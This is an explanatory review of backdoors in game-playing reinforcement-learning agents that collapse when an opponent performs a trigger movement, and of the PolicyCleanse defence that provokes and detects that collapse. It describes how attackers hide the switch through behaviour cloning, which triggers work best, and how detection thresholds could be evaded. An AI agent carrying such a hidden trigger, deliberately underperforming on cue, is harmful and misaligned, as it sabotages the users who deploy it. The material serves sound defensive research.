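# Detecting backdoored game-playing agents by provoking a collapse in their performance

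## Competitive games and triggers made of behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error: the agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and learns to favour actions that earn more. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone plants in an agent and that stays dormant until a particular signal, the trigger, appears. When an agent has learned to play against an opponent, the opponent's movements can serve as the trigger. Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021) built what they describe as the first backdoor of this kind in *BACKDOORL* (the attack is usually written BackdooRL). *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022; presented at the computer-vision conference ICCV in 2023) proposed a defence that trains a separate policy to provoke the suspect agent and treats an abnormal fall in that agent's reward as the sign of a backdoor.

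### Policies, returns and the two-player game

At each short time step of a simulated game, an agent receives an observation and responds with an action, both of which are lists of numbers. The agent's policy, written π, is its rule for choosing an action from an observation. In the games below, the policy is a neural network that outputs the centre of a bell curve for each joint of a simulated body, and the agent draws its action at random from those curves.

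After every step the environment pays out a reward. An agent's aim is a high discounted return, the sum of all its rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here r is the reward at step t, and γ is the discount factor, which lies between 0 and 1. *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the games, uses a γ of 0.995. At that value, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 61% as much as the same reward now, and one 500 steps away counts for about 8% as much.

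The usual model for two agents in the same environment is the two-player Markov game. It has a set of states S, a set of actions for each player (A₁ and A₂), a transition function T and a reward function for each player (R₁ and R₂). Both players act at once, and T gives the probability of each possible next state given the current state and both actions. "Markov" means that these probabilities do not otherwise depend on the game's earlier history. The players usually see only part of the state. Bansal and colleagues give each agent only the parts relevant to its own body, its opponent and the task.

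Learning in such a game is awkward when both players learn, because each one's best policy depends on what the other is currently doing. Bansal and colleagues found that if they always trained an agent against the newest version of its opponent, one side pulled ahead early and the other never recovered. The difficulty disappears once one player stops learning. Suppose player 2 keeps to a fixed policy π₂. Player 1 can then treat the opponent as part of the environment, with the transition function

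$$T_1(s' \mid s, a_1) = \sum_{a_2} \pi_2(a_2 \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a_1, a_2)$$

(an integral replaces the sum when actions are continuous). Player 1's rewards account for the opponent in the same way. This leaves an ordinary single-player problem, so standard reinforcement learning can work on it.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Policies* that even someone who knows the game's physics perfectly does not know T₁, because π₂ is a black box. Reinforcement learning needs no formula for T₁, so an outside examiner can use it by playing against π₂ many times. They also consider a fixed opponent realistic, because developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it.

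Both attacks and defences use the reduction. Gleave and colleagues use it to train adversarial policies, opponents that beat one fixed agent by exploiting its natural weaknesses, with no backdoor involved. Wang and colleagues use it to produce the losing behaviour that their backdoor activates. PolicyCleanse freezes the suspect agent and trains a probing policy whose reward is the negative of the suspect agent's.

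The formula above makes player 2's action depend only on the present state, but the backdoored agents of Wang and colleagues run on an LSTM, a type of network that carries information forward from earlier steps. Such an agent can therefore go on losing after the trigger has passed. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026), a later defence that looks for triggers by tree search, keeps the mathematics intact by treating whether the agent has been triggered as part of the state. The defender cannot observe that part. This implies, though it is an inference and not a statement from these papers, that a probing policy plays with one decisive variable hidden and learns about it only from the suspect agent's actions and rewards.

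### The four games

Bansal and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, built their games in MuJoCo, which simulates rigid bodies, joints and contact forces. Each player is either an ant, with four legs and 8 powered joints, or a humanoid, with two legs and 17 powered joints. An action sets the effort at each powered joint with one continuous number. Observations contain many more numbers, which cover the agent's own joint angles and velocities, the contact forces on its body, and the opponent's relative position and joint angles, with further physical quantities for humanoids. In Sumo, the agent also receives its torso's orientation, both players' distances from the edge of the ring and the time left.

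Both backdoor papers use the same four combinations of game and body. The sizes come from the appendix to PolicyCleanse.

| Game | Body | How a player wins | Numbers in an observation | Numbers in an action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (ants) | Ant | Reaches the line on the far side before the opponent does | 122 | 8 |
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | Humanoid | Same rule | 380 | 17 |
| You Shall Not Pass | Humanoid | The runner wins by crossing the line, the blocker by preventing it | 380 | 17 |
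| Sumo | Humanoid | Knocks the opponent down or pushes it out of a round arena | 395 | 17 |

The winner normally receives +1000 and the loser −1000, but the games are not strictly zero-sum. Both players receive −1000 if neither runner reaches its line in Run to Goal or if a Sumo match ends in a draw. In You Shall Not Pass, a blocker that stops the runner but is lying on the ground at the end receives 0.

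Sumo's rules also differ between papers, which affects any comparison between them. In the version that Wang and colleagues use, the game is a tie if a player falls before its opponent has touched it, so a backdoored agent that topples over untouched draws instead of losing. Gleave and colleagues changed the rule so that whoever is still standing wins, with or without contact.

A defender who watches only a few dozen steps would learn little from rewards given at the end of the game. However, Bansal and colleagues also defined rewards for every step, which they used to teach basic movement and phased out after roughly the first 10–15% of training. In Run to Goal, the reward at each step is forward speed plus a term for staying upright, minus penalties for effort and hard impacts and minus the remaining distance to the goal. The upright term is +5 for a humanoid whose body is above a set height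 and −5 for one below it; for ants the values are +1 and −1. Guo and colleagues use these games' reward settings and plot the suspect agent's accumulated reward step by step, which presupposes rewards at each step. A fall lowers a humanoid's reward by 10 points a step and an ant's by only 2, before counting any change in speed or distance, so a collapse should be easier to see in a humanoid.

Each game also has partly random starting conditions, set by a single number called the environment seed. The same two agents can play quite a different game under another seed.

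### What makes an agent trojaned

A trojaned agent plays normally until a trigger appears and then plays to lose. Guo and colleagues, following the attack paper, write its policy as a switch:

$$\pi_T(s) = \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{win}}(s) & \text{until the trigger appears} \\ \pi_{\text{fail}}(s) & \text{once it has appeared} \end{cases}$$

The winning policy plays competently, and the failing policy plays to lose. In BackdooRL, the failing policy is designed to lose as quickly as possible, because the network's memory of the trigger fades.

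Wang and colleagues point out that if the formula were written into the program as a literal switch, anyone who read the code could find it. They therefore use the switch only to generate example games, then train one network to imitate them by behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning on recorded actions. The finished agent contains no separate failing policy that an examiner could locate and remove. It follows the formula imperfectly and still wins some games after the trigger.

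The definition above is narrower than some others because it requires the agent to switch to a losing policy. *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which the trigger causes a short, fixed sequence of actions, after which the agent returns to normal play. PolicyCleanse depends on the switch to a losing policy because it measures a lasting drop in reward.

### Triggers on the input and triggers in behaviour

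Most earlier work on backdoors in reinforcement learning put the trigger directly into what the agent sees. The standard example, *TrojDRL* (2019), used Atari video games. It stamped a block of colour on the screen image in a small share of the training inputs and altered the corresponding rewards. To set off such a backdoor later, the attacker needs to modify the agent's observation.

Wang and colleagues object that an attacker often cannot change an agent's observations at will. A driver can change what a self-driving car's camera records by moving in front of it, but cannot remove a landmark from the image. Gleave and colleagues make the same argument about financial markets, where a trader can place orders that appear in a rival's data feed but cannot change third parties' orders.

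A behavioural trigger stays within this limit. It is a sequence of actions that the opponent performs, and it reaches the suspect agent only through the physics of the game. In Sumo, a humanoid observes 395 numbers, of which 24 are the positions of the opponent's joints, by the count of Gleave and colleagues. An attacker with write access to the input could alter all 395, whereas an opponent sets those 24 by moving and influences the rest only indirectly, for instance by pushing. But the attacker needs no access to the other player's system during the game, and the trigger can look entirely ordinary, like the one Wang and colleagues mainly use, which is standing still.

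The division between visual and behavioural triggers is less sharp than it appears in the early papers. In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) also regard direct control of observations as a fragile assumption outside simulation, but they still use a visual trigger, printing small patches and placing them where the camera of a real wheeled robot will see them. Chen and colleagues go further and treat a patch as a behavioural trigger of length one, in which the attacker's "action" is choosing whether and where to show it. For a defender, then, a large part of the difference between the two kinds of trigger is their length.

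### Why a behavioural trigger is hard to find

Defences for image classifiers often try to reconstruct the trigger by searching for the smallest change to an image that flips the classifier's answer. This kind of trigger is stateless, meaning that it is either in the image or not. According to Guo and colleagues, the search is much larger in a competitive game because the trigger is a sequence of actions whose length the defender does not know, and each action can take continuous values.

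The default trigger in the PolicyCleanse experiments lasts 25 steps, which for a humanoid means 425 numbers. If the defender considered only three settings for each joint (push one way, push the other, or rest), there would be about 129 million possible actions at each step, and the number of possible 25-step sequences would have 203 digits. The defender also cannot assume that the trigger lasts 25 steps, since Wang and colleagues tried triggers from 5 to 100 steps long.

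Testing a candidate sequence is also slow. The defender must play it against the suspect agent and then wait, because a triggered agent takes a number of steps to fail. The result also depends on the starting position, since the same joint movements can make a body fall under one seed but not another.

Detection is feasible because the defender need not recover the attacker's exact sequence. Chen and colleagues define the goal as finding the sequence of opponent actions that minimises the suspect agent's expected return. Guo and colleagues accept a pseudo-trigger, meaning any behaviour that makes the suspect agent collapse, and note that a network trained to recognise a trigger may not have learned its precise form. This imprecision helps the defender, because if a trojaned agent responded only to a perfect copy of the trigger, a nearly correct attempt would earn the probing policy no extra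 reward, and the policy would have little signal to learn from. With the relaxed goal, however, a low return is evidence of a backdoor only if clean agents do not collapse in the same way.

### Who supplies the agent and what the defender has

Wang and colleagues assume that a user either pays an outside developer to train an agent for some task or downloads a ready-made one, and that the developer is malicious and controls all of the training. The user can inspect the program for suspicious structure but cannot recognise a backdoor in a neural network's parameters.

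Downloading models is common. Liu and colleagues cite over 2.6 billion downloads of pre-trained models from Hugging Face, though this figure covers models in general and doesn't measure how many contain backdoors. Their own attack weakens the assumption about control, because the malicious party supplies only an opponent for the user's agent to practise against, and that opponent makes only legal moves. With triggers in 3% of the training data, the backdoor still responded more than 90% of the time in the best case. A user who trains an agent at home against a downloaded sparring partner may therefore have reason to test the agent too.

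In PolicyCleanse, Guo and colleagues assume that the defender can run the suspect agent at will and has access to its environment, including the observations, state transitions and the agent's true rewards. The defender cannot access the training process or the value network, a second network that many training methods build alongside the policy to estimate the future return from a given state. With access to the value network, the defender could presumably watch for a sudden drop in its estimate instead of continuing the game and adding up the rewards.

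PolicyCleanse can detect a backdoor without access to the suspect agent's parameters, since the agent only has to play. Repair does need the parameters because it retrains the network, which is why Chen and colleagues list PolicyCleanse among the defences that require access to them. An agent that its supplier offers only as an online service therefore cannot be repaired this way.

The environment is the harder requirement to meet. For a simulated wrestling match, the defender can run the original software. For a robot or a communication network, someone has to build a simulator first, although Chen and colleagues argue that industry increasingly has one for its own testing. The simulator must also be trustworthy. Liu and colleagues observe that practitioners download environments as well as agents. If the supplier of a trojaned agent had also written the reward function, the defender could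 no longer trust the total reward, which the test depends on.

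## Attack experiments: how far a triggered agent falls

Wang and colleagues were the first to measure how much worse a trojaned agent plays once triggered. In their attack paper, presented at the artificial-intelligence conference IJCAI in 2021, they report that the trigger lowers the agent's win rate by 17 to 37 percentage points, depending on the game.

### One network, two policies

The trojaned agent learns to imitate play from two kinds of recorded games. In the first, a competent agent plays an opponent that never shows the trigger. In the second, the opponent shows the trigger and a failing agent then loses. Wang and colleagues do not label the agent's recorded observations to mark when the backdoor is active, so the network has to recognise the trigger from how the opponent's movements change those observations.

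The attacker wants a brief trigger because a long one is easier to notice. Once the trigger ends, the agent has to rely on its fading memory of it. Wang and colleagues put the length of an LSTM's memory at hundreds of steps, so the agent has to lose within that time, before it forgets the trigger.

The simplest way to lose is to stop moving, but this can be slow. In Run to Goal, a motionless ant blocks its opponent's path, and the opponent needs many steps to get around it. Wang and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to train the failing policy to get a low reward, with a penalty for every step that the game continues. They then measured how long this policy and an inactive agent each took to lose to a normal opponent.

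| Game | Average steps to failure, fast-failing policy | Average steps to failure, inactive agent |
|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (ants) | 223 | 266 |
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 54 | 110 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 63 | 72 |
| Sumo | 40 | 61 |

The trained policy fails 12% to 51% sooner. These times are for the failing policy alone, before the network has learned to imitate it. Wang and colleagues also sampled 500 games with the finished agent, which generally lasted 40 to 100 steps, with most around 60 to 70. That range cannot be typical of the ants, whose failing policy takes 223 steps on average, so the sample presumably comes mainly from the humanoid games.

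A triggered humanoid may have lost within about 50 steps, but a triggered ant's game is usually still undecided by then. A defender running a short test therefore has to judge the ant by its reward. That reward is a useful signal because the attacker trained the failing policy to make it low.

Guo and colleagues later found some support for the argument about memory. They made a version of the backdoor whose failing policy loses more slowly, to test whether it could evade their detector. This version took 14% to 59% longer to fail than the original, and its effectiveness fell by more than 19.6% in all four games. They attribute this partly to the network's limited memory and partly to a weaker failing policy, but their experiment does not separate the two causes.

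### Wins, ties and losses

Wang and colleagues measured how often the trojaned agent won, tied and lost, first against an opponent that never showed the trigger and then against one that did. The table gives each rate without the trigger before the arrow and with the trigger after it.

| Game | Wins | Ties | Losses | Change in wins (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (ants) | 49.9% → 23.8% | 5.1% → 2.4% | 45.0% → 73.8% | −26.1 |
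| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 47.1% → 9.9% | 0.7% → 69.3% | 52.2% → 20.8% | −37.2 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 49.9% → 17.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 50.1% → 83.0% | −32.9 |
| Sumo | 28.1% → 10.9% | 42.2% → 54.7% | 29.7% → 34.4% | −17.2 |

Wang and colleagues generally based their win rates on 1000 games. Over 1000 games, chance alone would move a rate near 50% by about three points in either direction, so all four drops are much too large to be noise. Sumo has the smallest drop in percentage points, but it also starts from the lowest win rate. The Sumo agent loses 61% of the wins it had before, more than the ant's 52%.

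The trigger makes the agent win less often in all four games, but it doesn't always make it lose more often. In Run to Goal with humanoids, the agent's loss rate falls by 31.4 points, to less than half its rate without the trigger, because more than two thirds of the games now end in a tie. Wang and colleagues report that the trigger raises the failing rate by 4% to 33%, which fits only the other three games, where losses rise by 4.7, 28.8 and 32.9 points.

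Because so many games end in ties, the opponent often fails to benefit from the backdoor. The opponent's win rate drops from 52.2% to 20.8% when it uses the trigger. On these figures, the backdoor can sabotage the agent in this game but is a poor way for a competitor to win.

The distinction between a tie and a defeat matters much less to a defender who monitors rewards, because Run to Goal and Sumo penalize both equally. The combined share of ties and defeats rises from 52.9% to 90.1% for the Run to Goal humanoid and from 71.9% to 89.1% in Sumo. A detector that counted only defeats would miss the backdoor in the Run to Goal humanoid and detect very little of its effect in Sumo.

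Wang and colleagues also compared the untriggered agent with a baseline from matches between two normal agents. In three of the four games, the win rates differed by 1.1 percentage points or less, a gap too small for ordinary testing to reveal. In Sumo, the trojaned agent won 28.1% of its matches against the baseline's 35.5% and tied more often, so the backdoor seems to damage normal play in that game.

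The baseline comes from two agents playing normally, so it does not show how a clean agent copes with an opponent that performs the trigger. Some of the change in results could come from the opponent's odd behaviour rather than the backdoor. If the opponent is a runner that stands still at the start, a clean agent would probably win more often, and the measured drop would then understate the backdoor's effect. But this is a guess about how clean agents react, and it needs to be tested.

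### Longer triggers and other movements

Wang and colleagues consider their default trigger, standing still, a balance between too obvious and too stealthy. PolicyCleanse's probing policy also stands still during the observing phase. The opponent usually performs the trigger at the start of the game. In Sumo it waits until about step 60, because the failing policy takes only 40 steps to fall, and a player that falls before any contact only ties.

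Wang and colleagues played 1000 games at each of five trigger lengths. The table gives the trojaned agent's win rate. The first row repeats the no-trigger win rates from the main experiment.

| Trigger length | Run to Goal (ants) | Run to Goal (humanoids) | You Shall Not Pass | Sumo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 49.9% | 47.1% | 49.9% | 28.1% |
| 5 steps | 40.9% | 11.2% | 27.8% | 15.9% |
| 10 steps | 31.7% | 14.9% | 19.9% | 8.7% |
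| 30 steps | 16.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| 50 steps | 17.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.1% |
| 100 steps | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.7% |

Longer triggers generally do more damage, though not every increase in length adds damage. The paper's claim that a longer trigger brings a higher win rate matches its table only if the win rate is the opponent's.

A five-step trigger takes the Run to Goal humanoid from 47.1% to 11.2%, while the ant loses only 9 points. The argument about memory implies this difference, since the humanoid has to keep failing for about 50 steps after the trigger ends and the ant for more than 200. But the comparison is an inference from two separate tables, and the two games also differ in other ways, so it supports the argument without proving it. With a 100-step trigger, memory hardly matters for the humanoids, because the failing policy would normally finish before the trigger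 ends.

In Sumo, trigger length mainly affects whether the agent ties or loses. With triggers of 5 or 10 steps, it ties more than 80% of games and loses fewer than 5%. With triggers of 30 steps or more, it ties 54% to 58% and loses roughly a third. The win rate stays near 10% for triggers of 10 steps or more.

The trigger length that works best on the finished agent can differ from the one used to train it. Guo and colleagues note that 40 steps, rather than the default 25, set off trojaned ants most effectively. This helps a defender who does not know which length the attacker chose, because the agent also responds to other lengths.

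Standing still is not the most damaging trigger. Wang and colleagues also tried a shift to the left and, for the humanoids only, a bent left arm.

| Game | Win rate, standing still | Win rate, shift to the left | Win rate, left arm bent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (ants) | 23.8% | 22.9% | – |
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 9.9% | 2.9% | 4.0% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 17.0% | 21.8% | 0.0% |
| Sumo | 10.9% | 6.0% | 3.7% |

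The bent arm is a more effective trigger than standing still in all three humanoid games, and in You Shall Not Pass the agent never won against it. So the network can learn to respond to a small change in posture as well as to an opponent that stops moving. But two alternatives are a small sample of the possible movements, and both are simple.

How far the win rate falls also depends on how much of the training data contains the backdoor. In Run to Goal with ants, when Wang and colleagues raised this share from 10% to 40%, the triggered agent's win rate fell from 44.2% to 26.0%. At 10%, the triggered win rate was less than 6 percentage points below the untriggered rate in the main experiment. An attacker who accepts such a weak effect would presumably also leave the defender a weaker signal.

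### What other groups found when they rebuilt it

Two other groups have since rebuilt the attack, so the evidence no longer comes only from its inventors. The first, Guo and colleagues, needed trojaned agents to test PolicyCleanse. They trained 50 for each game and body, each with different random trigger actions, a wider range than the three movements in the original paper.

Guo and colleagues also made agents whose failing policy acts at random or stands still. These failed less reliably than the fast-failing kind, in at most 39.4% of games for ants and 75.9% for humanoids. The ant figure is below the 45.0% of games that the original trojaned ant lost with no trigger, so the two papers' rates are probably not comparable. The comparison within Guo and colleagues' own experiments is still consistent with the original argument for training a policy to fail fast.

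Guo and colleagues made dozens of attempts at Sumo with ants, but the resulting agents mostly stood still, which led to very long games and many ties. Wang and colleagues, whom they consulted, attributed this to the ant's stability. The backdoor did work with humanoids, but the agent also often fell when its opponent did something that was neither the trigger nor normal play. Guo and colleagues suspect that the network had overfitted to the normal opponent in its training games. If so, the Sumo agent collapses partly because it is fragile against unfamiliar opponents in general, and a detector that provokes a collapse has not necessarily found the planted trigger.

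The second reconstruction, by Chen and colleagues, found a much smaller effect. In Run to Goal with humanoids, their trojaned agent won 34.7% of games when the opponent used the trigger. They also tested a clean agent against triggers, a comparison missing from the original paper, and it won 47.0%, or 12.3 points more. That gap is a third of the 37.2 points that Wang and colleagues measured between games with and without the trigger. The clean agent did about as well as the original baseline of 47.4%, which suggests that the triggers did it little harm. The two papers' results must therefore differ mostly because their trojaned agents responded to the trigger with different strength, but the reason for this is unclear from the figures.

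Chen and colleagues also tested how selective the backdoors are. For each environment seed, they let an opponent play up to 1000 games of random actions, and they counted the seeds on which at least one game set off the backdoor. On average, this happened on 3.0% of seeds for trojaned humanoids and 58.6% for trojaned ants. In this game, random actions are therefore fairly unlikely to set off a humanoid's backdoor, but they can easily set off an ant's if the opponent tries enough times.

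The attack is still a standard test for new defences. *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) treats it as the model for its category of attacks that come from an opponent's actions, and includes the games of Bansal and colleagues among those it uses. Reusing the attack makes results easier to compare, but it also makes much of the evidence about defences depend on one design.

All of these experiments with an opponent's movements as the trigger took place in simulation. Wang and colleagues write that the conditions for their attack exist throughout safety-critical systems such as self-driving cars and automated trading, but they tested neither. Other backdoors have been tested on physical robots. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) claims to be the first to demonstrate a reinforcement-learning backdoor that triggers harmful behaviour in real robots, using a wheeled Turtlebot and a Fetch robot,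 and Huang and colleagues tested their printed patches on a TurtleBot3. Neither experiment was a competitive game between two agents, and both used research robots, not systems in commercial use.

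## How the probing policy is trained and read

PolicyCleanse plays the same short test game many times. In each game, the probing policy acts in front of the suspect agent for a few steps, then stands still while the defender adds up the suspect agent's reward. If the total is low enough, the probing policy receives a large final reward, and training makes the behaviour that led to it more likely in later games. The defender repeats the procedure under several environment seeds and calls the suspect agent trojaned if the probing policy succeeds under any of them.

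### The reward curves behind the design

The design comes from a pilot experiment in which Guo and colleagues ran a failing policy and a winning policy separately, each against an opponent that moved at random. They ran the failing policy directly, so they needed no trigger. They plotted the accumulated reward at each step under different environment seeds. The policies are hard to tell apart at the first step, but the failing policy's total then drops. Guo and colleagues conclude that a defender should wait about 40 steps or more before judging.

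The upright bonus in Bansal and colleagues' reward formula may explain why the difference takes time to appear. A humanoid that has just begun to topple still receives the bonus and earns nearly as much as a healthy one. The difference becomes large only once the humanoid is on the ground, where it loses 200 points over twenty steps.

Guo and colleagues also report that a triggered agent does badly even when its opponent stands still, so the defender can stop acting after a while and watch. But the pilot shows the failing policy at its clearest. A finished trojaned agent only imitates that policy, so its reward curve may separate later than in the pilot, or in some games not at all.

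The first version of the method was called TrojanSeeker. *Backdoor Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Li and Liu, 2022) describes a further experiment that changed the attacker's trigger actions by random amounts, with 1,000 games of each kind. The trojaned agent's failure rate fell smoothly as the changes grew larger. Actions that only resemble the trigger can therefore still make the agent fail, but less often than the trigger itself. The ICCV paper supports the design with the reward curves alone.

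### The performing phase

The suspect agent's policy stays frozen, so only the probing policy changes from one game to the next. The probing policy is a small network with two layers of 64 units. It receives the same kind of observation as the suspect agent and controls the same kind of body.

The probing policy's network has no memory and chooses each action from the current observation alone. Its movements can still vary over time because the position of the body it controls changes at each step. In Sumo, the observation also includes the time left, which the policy could use to time its movements. In the other games, the policy would presumably have difficulty learning a trigger that requires holding one pose for an exact number of steps and then changing it.

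The performing phase lasts N steps, where N is 40 for ants and 10 for humanoids. The agents that Guo and colleagues tested had a 25-step trigger, so a humanoid's 10-step pseudo-trigger cannot be a complete copy of the attacker's. A complete copy may be unnecessary, since Wang and colleagues found that triggers of 5 and 10 steps already caused most of the damage in Run to Goal with humanoids. For ants, 40 steps is also the trigger length that worked best on the finished agents.

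Guo and colleagues chose N using the pilot curves, the attack paper, and observations of trojaned agents that they had kept out of the main tests. A defender testing agents in a new game may therefore have to build some trojaned agents first to find out how long the phase should be.

At every step of the performing phase, the probing policy's reward is the suspect agent's reward with the sign reversed.

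### The observing phase and the full objective

The probing policy then stands still for M = 50 steps. The defender adds up the suspect agent's rewards over this period and reverses the sign:

$$R_{\text{sum}} = -\sum_{t=N}^{N+M-1} R_T^{(t)}$$

Here R_T is the suspect agent's reward at step t. A high R_sum means the suspect agent did badly. The whole test takes 60 steps for a humanoid and 90 for an ant. Wang and colleagues estimate that a triggered agent's memory lasts hundreds of steps, so it would still remember the trigger during the test.

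Guo and colleagues introduced the wait to make the failing behaviour easier to distinguish. It probably also limits physical interference, though they do not mention this. A probing policy that kept moving could lower the suspect agent's reward by shoving it or getting in its way, even if that agent were clean. Once the probing policy has to stand still, it can no longer push, although an ant that stops in the middle of the track is still an obstacle.

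If R_sum indicates a collapse, the probing policy receives a final reward of +1000, and otherwise −1000. These are the amounts that the games themselves pay for a win and a defeat. Training adjusts the probing policy's parameters, θ, to maximise the sum of both phases:

$$\max_{\theta} \; \underbrace{\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} -\gamma^t R_T^{(t)}}_{\text{performing phase}} \; + \; \underbrace{\gamma^N R_S^{(N)}}_{\text{observing phase}}$$

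The final reward, R_S, counts as arriving at step N, when the probing policy's own game ends. The discount factor γ is 0.995, so the final reward keeps about 95% of its value for a humanoid (0.995¹⁰) and about 82% for an ant (0.995⁴⁰).

| | Ants | Humanoids |
|---|---|---|
| Performing phase (N) | 40 steps | 10 steps |
| Observing phase (M) | 50 steps | 50 steps |
| Final reward after discounting | +818 or −818 | +951 or −951 |
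| Evidence of a collapse | Unusually low total reward | A fall |

The final reward is not discounted over the 50 observing steps. Discounting it over those steps would reduce it to 74% of its value for a humanoid and 64% for an ant.

Even after discounting, the final reward outweighs everything else. Succeeding instead of failing adds 1,902 points in a humanoid game and 1,637 in an ant game. If the suspect agent spent the whole performing phase on the ground instead of upright, the upright term would add only about 98 points for a humanoid and 73 for an ant. These figures assume that the per-step rewards of Bansal and colleagues apply in full.

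The smaller rewards are still useful because the final reward is all or nothing. Until the probing policy first succeeds, it receives the same −1000 however close it came. In PolicyCleanse, the reversed rewards can be higher for movements that disturb the suspect agent slightly more. Bansal and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained agents to win, because an untrained humanoid almost never wins by accident, and they found step-by-step rewards crucial in the early stages.

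### How the probing policy learns

Guo and colleagues train the probing policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm that Bansal and colleagues used to train the original players. In each iteration, the program plays a batch of games and estimates each action's advantage, written Â, which measures how much better than expected the game went after that action. It then adjusts the network to make actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

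PPO limits the size of each adjustment. It compares the new probability of an action with the old one through the ratio

$$l_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

and maximises

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(l_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(l_t,\, 0.8,\, 1.2)\, \hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

where "clip" replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2. If an action turned out well, raising its probability increases L only until the probability is 20% above its old value. (For continuous actions, such as joint efforts, the probabilities are densities.) The limit prevents a few lucky games from changing the whole policy at once.

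To estimate advantages, the defender trains a value network for the probing policy and does not need the suspect agent's own.

The settings for advantage estimation make long performing phases harder to learn from. PPO here uses generalized advantage estimation, which multiplies the influence of later events by 0.95 per step on top of the discount. At the start of training, before the value network has learned anything useful, the first action of a humanoid game therefore receives about 57% of the final reward as direct credit, compared with about 11% in an ant game. Until the value network can recognise promising positions, a probing ant learns mostly about its last few movements. This is calculated from the published settings, not reported by Guo and colleagues, but it is one reason to expect slower progress with ants.

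### What counts as a collapse

For humanoids, the probing policy is judged to have found a pseudo-trigger if the suspect agent falls. Guo and colleagues reason that a trojaned humanoid has to fall to lose. This rule needs no measurements of normal play, and a fall is easy to recognise. However, a humanoid in Run to Goal can also lose by staying on its feet and never crossing its line. If an attacker trained the failing policy to lose this way, the rule would miss the backdoor, even if the agent's reward dropped sharply.

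A 90-step test usually ends before an ant agent whose backdoor has been triggered has lost. Guo and colleagues therefore check whether an ant's total reward is abnormally low compared with its usual total.

The defender first has the suspect ant play 500 times against an opponent that does nothing, and records its total reward over M steps each time, with the sign reversed. Call this list of 500 numbers R_arr. Its median is the typical result. The defender then measures how far each number lies from the median and takes the median of those distances, which is called the median absolute deviation (MAD). The anomaly index of a new result is its distance above the typical result, measured in scaled MADs:

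$$\text{anomaly index} = \frac{R_{\text{sum}} - \text{median}(R_{\text{arr}})}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

The constant 1.4826 converts the MAD into a standard deviation. In a normal distribution, half of all values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the median, so the MAD equals 0.6745 standard deviations, and 1 divided by 0.6745 is 1.4826. An index of 4 then corresponds to four standard deviations.

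Guo and colleagues flag any result with an index of 4 or more. Setting the index to 4 and solving for R_sum gives the threshold:

$$T = \text{median}(R_{\text{arr}}) + 4 \times 1.4826 \times \text{MAD}$$

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the suspect ant plays five games instead of 500 against the inactive opponent, and earns 90, 96, 100, 104 and 110.

1. With the signs reversed, the results are −90, −96, −100, −104 and −110, and their median is −100.
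2. Their distances from the median are 10, 4, 0, 4 and 10, so the MAD is 4.
3. The threshold is −100 + 4 × 1.4826 × 4, or about −76.

The defender flags any test in which the ant earns about 76 or less. If the ant earns 60 after the probing policy acts, R_sum is −60, which is above the threshold, and the anomaly index is 6.7. If it earns 80, the index is 3.4, and the test counts as a failure for the probing policy.

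The median makes the threshold resistant to a few odd games. Suppose the ant had stumbled in the first game and earned 10 instead of 90. The median and the MAD would stay the same, so the threshold would too. But the mean would drop to 84 and the standard deviation would rise to about 37, so a cutoff four standard deviations below the mean would be about −65. The ant could then earn 60, or even nothing, without raising an alarm.

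Guo and colleagues used a fixed threshold of 70 for ants in the TrojanSeeker version, so an ant was flagged only if it accumulated −70 points or worse during the observing phase. The later formula adapts the threshold to each suspect agent, so a clean but clumsy ant with erratic rewards gets a more lenient threshold than a steady one.

### Weak points in the ant threshold

The inactive opponent is a sensible comparison because the probing policy is also inactive during the observing phase, so a motionless ant can get in the suspect agent's way in both sets of games. However, if the defender records the comparison totals from the start of each game, they cover steps 1 to 50, whereas the observing phase covers steps 41 to 90. In Run to Goal, an agent's reward rises as it approaches its line, so a healthy ant should earn more in the later period. That would make false alarms rarer and weak backdoors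 easier to miss.

A more serious problem arises if the trigger is standing still, as it was in the main experiments of Wang and colleagues. The inactive opponent would then show the trigger in all 500 comparison games. The median is reliable only if fewer than half of the results are abnormal, and a trojaned ant might well collapse in more than half of these games. In the example above, the typical return might then be 60 instead of 100, and a return of 60 in the test would look normal.

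No source discusses this case, and it did not arise in the trials of Guo and colleagues, who gave each trojaned agent random trigger actions. A defender could guard against it by comparing the ant's rewards when it faces an inactive opponent and when it faces an ordinary one, and treating a large gap as suspicious in itself.

The threshold also assumes that normal results follow a bell curve. If they do, about one game in 32,000 crosses it by chance. A training run has thousands of iterations, each with a batch of games, so an accidental crossing is quite possible. A defender should therefore check that a pseudo-trigger works repeatedly before relying on it. If a clean ant has a second, less common way of playing that earns much less, chance crossings could be far more frequent than the bell curve implies.

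### One seed for each probing policy, many seeds for each agent

Each probing policy trains with a single environment seed, so every game begins under the same conditions. Guo and colleagues fix the seed because starting conditions affect whether the backdoor activates. In the TrojanSeeker version, they say it can be activated from roughly 70% of initial states. If the seed changed from game to game, a probing policy could perform a valid pseudo-trigger, receive −1000 because the starting position was unsuitable, and then learn to avoid the behaviour it was supposed to find.

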